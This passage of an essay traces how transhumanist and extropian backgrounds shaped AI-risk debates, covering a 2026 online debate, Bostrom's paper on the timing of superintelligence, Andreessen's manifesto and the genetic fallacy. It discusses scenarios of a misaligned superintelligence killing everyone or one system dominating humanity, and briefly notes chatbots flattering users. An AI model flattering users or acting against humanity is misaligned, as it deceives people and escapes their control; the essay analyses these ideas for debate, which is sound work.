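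Half a century after Wiener's warnings, the early safety community built a research programme around the one about purposes, but not around those about power and jobs. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener argued that the real danger of the machines of his day was that a small group might use them to control everyone else. He also warned a trade-union leader that automatic factories would put large numbers of people out of work. The community's choice among these warnings is better evidence that its outlook influenced its priorities than anything about Julian Huxley, although the arguments for a fast takeoff would also explain much of that choice.

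### People who came by another route

Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI without a transhumanist past, and many others have shared their concern. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The Centre calls them all experts, but members of the public could sign too.

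These people did not discover the danger independently. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, organized the letter, and Bengio's essay on rogue AI used the community's old example of wireheading. But enough researchers who did not hope to live forever accepted the argument after examining it to show that its appeal does not depend on transhumanist hopes, even if transhumanists supplied much of the vocabulary. Others, like LeCun, rejected it.

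### Same background, different conclusions

On 9 January 2026, four people from the extropians' mailing list met online to argue about AI: More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and longtime transhumanist. Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". Two written accounts follow the recording. The author of Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), who did not attend live, places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is unsigned. They agree about the main positions:

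| Speaker | What they stressed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | A treaty against building one, which governments would enforce by bombing if necessary |
| More | Everyone now alive is dying of ageing, and AI might prevent it | Development that counts the risks of not acting as well |
| Sandberg | Risks are real, and people might use AI to make biological weapons | Several layers of imperfect safeguards |
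| Vita-More | People and AI will have to adapt to each other | Some consideration for what machines prefer, and people who merge with AI |

The shared background did not determine which danger each of them put first. Yudkowsky talked mostly about misalignment. More feared that only a worldwide authoritarian government could stop AI development, which is a worry about concentration of power. According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg thought malicious users were a more concrete near-term danger than a hostile superintelligence. The only present-day fault that either account reports at any length is that chatbots flatter their users, which More raised. Discrimination does not appear in either. Summaries of a conversation of just over an hour are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the extropian background influenced the range of topics more than the conclusions.

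Yudkowsky once advised programmers to evade any regulation of AI, but he now wants the world's strongest governments to enforce a ban. In his example of how a treaty would work, the United States and China agree that nobody may build a superintelligence, and North Korea breaks the agreement. The two powers then destroy North Korea's data centres with conventional bombs, because they fear AI more than its nuclear weapons. Mindplex reports that he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Sandberg thought treaties could be more effective than people suppose, but expected AI to become harder to monitor as it needed less equipment.

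More asked why many AI systems, with different designs and training, should all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals is no safer than a machine with one if none of the thousand is friendly to you. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but will not give you a billion dollars. He explained why variety alone does not make machines kind, but not why machines with different goals would fail to restrain one another, the issue Hanson raised in 2008.

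In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, a podcast interview, More doubted that current language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon. If he is right, pausing their development would cause fewer deaths than he suggests, which weakens his case against a pause. In the debate he also said that these models had done nothing truly novel, but their later results in mathematics have refuted this.

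### Yudkowsky's present position

Yudkowsky set out his argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can predict what goals a system will have once it is much more capable. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like sweet food and invent sweeteners with no calories. They want an international agreement that would put even small clusters of advanced chips under supervision.

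Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent. But his argument no longer depends on transhumanist values, since a reader who only wants her children to grow up can accept that everyone's death would be terrible. His alternatives still reflect the old transhumanist hopes. In the debate he had "some hope" for making people more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He also imagined a hundred very cautious uploaded people improving one member of the group and watching what happens.

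He told the others that they disagreed about predictions, not values. That may be true of the four of them, but a paper Bostrom published soon afterwards, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), shows how much values can matter. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom as saying that one could answer Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

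Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence ended ageing. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises their average life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 per cent, the same limit that Bostrom's simplest model gives. Someone who put the risk at 96 per cent would still have an expected 56 years of life instead of 40. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd must object to something other than the prediction, such as ignoring future generations or treating a small chance of a very long life as worth nearly certain death.

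The simple model also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that building now carries a 50 per cent risk and gives people an average of 700 years of life. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 10 per cent, and 8 per cent of people would die in the meantime, the average rises to about 1,160 years. If the research works, waiting is therefore better even for people now alive. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress. He often recommends moving fast until near the end of development, when he sees a case for a pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not necessarily endorse this narrow moral standpoint, all things considered.

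The paper did not reassure other researchers on existential risk. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* called it an argument for accelerationism, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By contrast, Ćirković, who once edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, now calls the claim that AI will exterminate humanity "unsupported nonsense".

People in the Foresight Institute's circle are also split. In the institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, the computer scientist Mark Miller argues with Yudkowsky for four hours from what the institute calls similar premises. According to a notice from the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller most fears a single superintelligence that dominates everyone, and he thinks a pause would make one more likely. In 2001, Yudkowsky had welcomed such a superintelligence, as long as it was Friendly.

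### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape, made the most combative version of the optimists' case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. It credits technology and markets with nearly all human progress. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He named Ray Kurzweil and the economist Friedrich Hayek among his "patron saints". In the 1990s, More had used Hayek's argument about prices.

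The manifesto also lists enemies, by which Andreessen meant ideas and not people, including existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, and trust and safety. Gebru and Torres group Andreessen with Yudkowsky, but his list includes both Yudkowsky's main concern, existential risk, and Gebru's field, tech ethics. Andreessen had also adopted the label for a time, calling himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

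Andreessen's manifesto drew on effective accelerationism, a movement that started online in 2022 and wants to speed up technology with as few restraints as possible. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that the movement's members and the effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That seems roughly right about the distant future. But a shared vision cannot explain why one person demands a worldwide ban and another calls delay murder. Their different estimates of the danger explain more of the disagreement, and Andreessen also invests in companies that a ban would ruin.

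### Origins as evidence

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists could still test the structure, and it explained their results. Similarly, Wiener's argument about purposes is no weaker because some people who later repeated it wanted to have their bodies frozen after death.

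Becker and Ćirković both come close to this fallacy. Becker wrote of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", and Ćirković replied that a billionaire's foundation had supported Becker's book, but the funding on either side isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence is possible.

Origins do matter when someone asks for trust instead of offering evidence that others can check. Suppose you think a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, then learn that a group of experts believes in it. If such experts would believe in a real danger 80 per cent of the time and in an imaginary one 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises to:

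(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If you then discover that their hopes or their friends would have led them to believe in it 80 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, their opinion is not evidence, and your estimate should return to 10 per cent. It should not fall to zero, because their bias is not evidence that they are wrong.

The extropians wanted a superintelligence in time to save their own lives, which is a good reason to distrust their predictions of when it would arrive. Their hopes are a weaker reason to distrust their fears, because Yudkowsky wanted to believe that a superintelligence would be good and lost standing among other builders when he stopped believing it. His change of mind is therefore less likely to have come from wishful thinking. But bias could also have pushed him toward fear, since people like to feel that they are saving the world, and donors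 paid his institute to study the danger.

A priority is open to criticism based on its origins in a way that a factual claim is not, because no experiment can test whether a lost posthuman future is worse than a million unfair refusals. If a ranking of dangers depends on how much someone wants that future, others need to know this before they adopt the ranking. Gebru and Torres have a strong point here, and it does not depend on the offensive emails written by extropians.

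The fear of AI probably attracted attention and money at first partly because donors shared the early safety community's techno-optimist hopes, at least in Thiel's case. Later donors had more varied reasons, and governments responded to what actual models could do. Funding doesn't show whether a warning is true, since false warnings can attract large sums and true ones, like Wiener's, can go unfunded for decades.

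Gebru and Torres's claim about accountability also concerns how companies use the warning, not whether it is true. A company that talks about future machines may hope that people will overlook its present products, and most company frameworks set no limit on discrimination. But Andreessen, who wants little regulation, treats talk of existential risk as an enemy, not as useful cover. The bills before Congress would also make companies answer to government testers because of the fear of losing control. Talk of safety can therefore help a company avoid some obligations while bringing others, so checking the claim requires looking at what each company does when a binding rule is proposed.
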